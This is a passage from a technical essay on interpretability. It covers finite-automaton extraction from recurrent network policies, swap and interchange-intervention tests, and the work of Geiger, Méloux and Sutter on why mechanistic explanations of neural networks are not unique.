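Recordings can also make states look equivalent when they are not, because they may miss a rare branch. Suppose that, in one state, the policy takes a certain branch once in 10,000 visits on average. If the visits are independent, the probability that 10,000 visits miss the branch is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

Reducing this probability to 5% takes about 30,000 visits to a single state, and reducing it to 1% takes about 46,000. If the policy is in that state 0.1% of the time, 30,000 visits take about 30 million steps.

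If the recordings miss a branch, minimization can merge two states that should stay separate. Suppose a robot has two waiting states, one with its hands empty and one holding a glass. It behaves the same way in both unless an alarm sounds. Then it leaves immediately if its hands are empty, but puts the glass down first if it is holding one. If the recordings include an alarm only in the empty-handed state, the algorithm can merge the two. The resulting diagram will match every recording but wrongly show the robot leaving with the glass.

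*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* found that more data helps. Slimi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The machine may reject strings that the network accepts if there are too few recordings, or accept strings that the network rejects if the inputs are grouped imprecisely. They found neither error on the Tomita grammars, but these are an easy case, with only two input symbols and a few states that recur constantly.

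Testing the machine on new recordings of the same kind is a weak safeguard. If the original recordings and the test each include 10,000 visits, there is a 14% chance that both miss the branch. Putting the network in each state and deliberately giving it the rare observation is more efficient. For 2,000 raw states and 50 observation symbols, trying every pair once takes 100,000 single steps. With camera images, the researcher has to choose which observations to try.

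### Tests that connect states to the network

A swap test checks a merger directly. The researcher runs the policy through one history, then replaces its hidden vector with one from another history in the same minimal state. The policy then continues with the observations it would have received without the swap. If any later action changes, the merger was wrong. In the robot example, swapping the vectors for empty hands and holding a glass, then sounding the alarm, would reveal the mistake.

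For a recurrent network, this is still a test of behaviour, because the network does in the swapped run what it would do if the same observations followed the second history. Swapping also lets the researcher test combinations of history and observation that never occur in the task.

A researcher can test the raw states by swapping one vector for another in the same raw state of the original network and recording which raw states follow. If the raw machine is accurate, the swap should not change the sequence of raw states. Kolen's network would fail this test after a few steps. The test has to use the original network because a quantized one passes automatically.

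Another check is to train several quantizers, with different sizes and random starts, and record which pairs of histories each one separates. A pair that every quantizer separates is more likely to differ substantially in the network than a pair that only one separates. Comparing only the number of states would be less informative, because two quantizers can each find 100 states but divide the histories differently. Koul and colleagues' published comparison of quantizers for Atari covers only scores and the numbers of states and observations. Even if every quantizer separated a pair, that would show only that the difference is large enough for the autoencoders to preserve, not that the network uses it.

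The researcher should also test the raw machine on unseen inputs, such as longer episodes, delayed starts and rare observations. The test should check whether the raw machine predicts the next raw state as well as the next action, since the minimal machine can already predict actions. A raw machine that is only a collection of recorded episodes will soon receive an input for which it has no transition.

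### Whether a network has only one explanation

Swapping part of a hidden vector can provide evidence about mechanism that swapping the whole vector cannot. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, present a general theory of such tests. Setting a variable to the value it would have for another input is an interchange intervention. A network implements an algorithm if its states can be translated into the algorithm's states in a way that stays correct under interventions:

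$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

The translation may ignore distinctions in the network if doing so is consistent with the effects of interventions. Merging equivalent states meets this condition, so a network that counts ones modulo four implements the two-state parity machine as well as the four-state one. Passing a test for the two-state machine therefore does not show that the network has only two states.

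Conflicting explanations can also fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and looked for matching groups of neurons, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

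All these explanations describe a single truth table with four rows. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, so their totals overstate the variety of algorithms. But as the network grew from two to five units per layer, the median number of interpretations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

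Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that if the translation can take any form, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that each layer preserves all the information about the input.

If a parity network gives every history its own hidden vector, an unrestricted translation can convert each vector back into its history, and then into the state that any chosen parity machine would reach. The network then appears to count modulo 2, 4 or 6, depending on the machine chosen. Swapping whole vectors cannot rule out any of these readings, because the translation assigns each vector the same state after the swap.

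Sutter and colleagues also obtained perfect swap results from language models with random weights, which could not do the task, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The flexible translation had effectively learned to do the task itself. It failed when test sentences used names absent from its training data. Results from linear translations tracked the models' real performance more closely.

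Restricting the translation to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

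Suppose the neuron's value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural. A researcher takes a sentence about one man and replaces its component along the diagonal between these two directions with that of a sentence about one woman. This adds 1 to both values, so the verb value rises from −0.5 to +0.5 and the model switches from "is" to "are". The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, although it does not. Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

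Redundant memory could make such errors more likely because, like the extra neuron, a redundant distinction separates histories without affecting any output. In a parity network that counts in fours, a diagonal swap could combine the difference between A and C with the difference between odd and even. The output would then seem to depend on whether the network had seen zero ones or two. Swapping the two directions separately would expose the error, but in a trained network the researcher first has to find those directions.

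Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that explanations need not be unique if they predict behaviour or help people to control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to single out one explanation, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They also acknowledge that results from toy networks may not carry over to large language models. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about implementation are best explored in connection with generalization and prediction, and the failed translation on new names supports this view.

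A complete minimal machine is enough to predict an extracted policy's actions, and it is unique. To explain how the network produces those actions, researchers need rival raw machines that make different predictions about hidden vectors. A researcher who thinks a parity network counts in fours could fit the translation between hidden vectors and machine states on sequences with up to ten ones, then test it on sequences with eleven to twenty. If the network does count in fours, the vectors after 12 and 16 ones should fall in the cluster for A, and those after 14 and 18 in the cluster for C.
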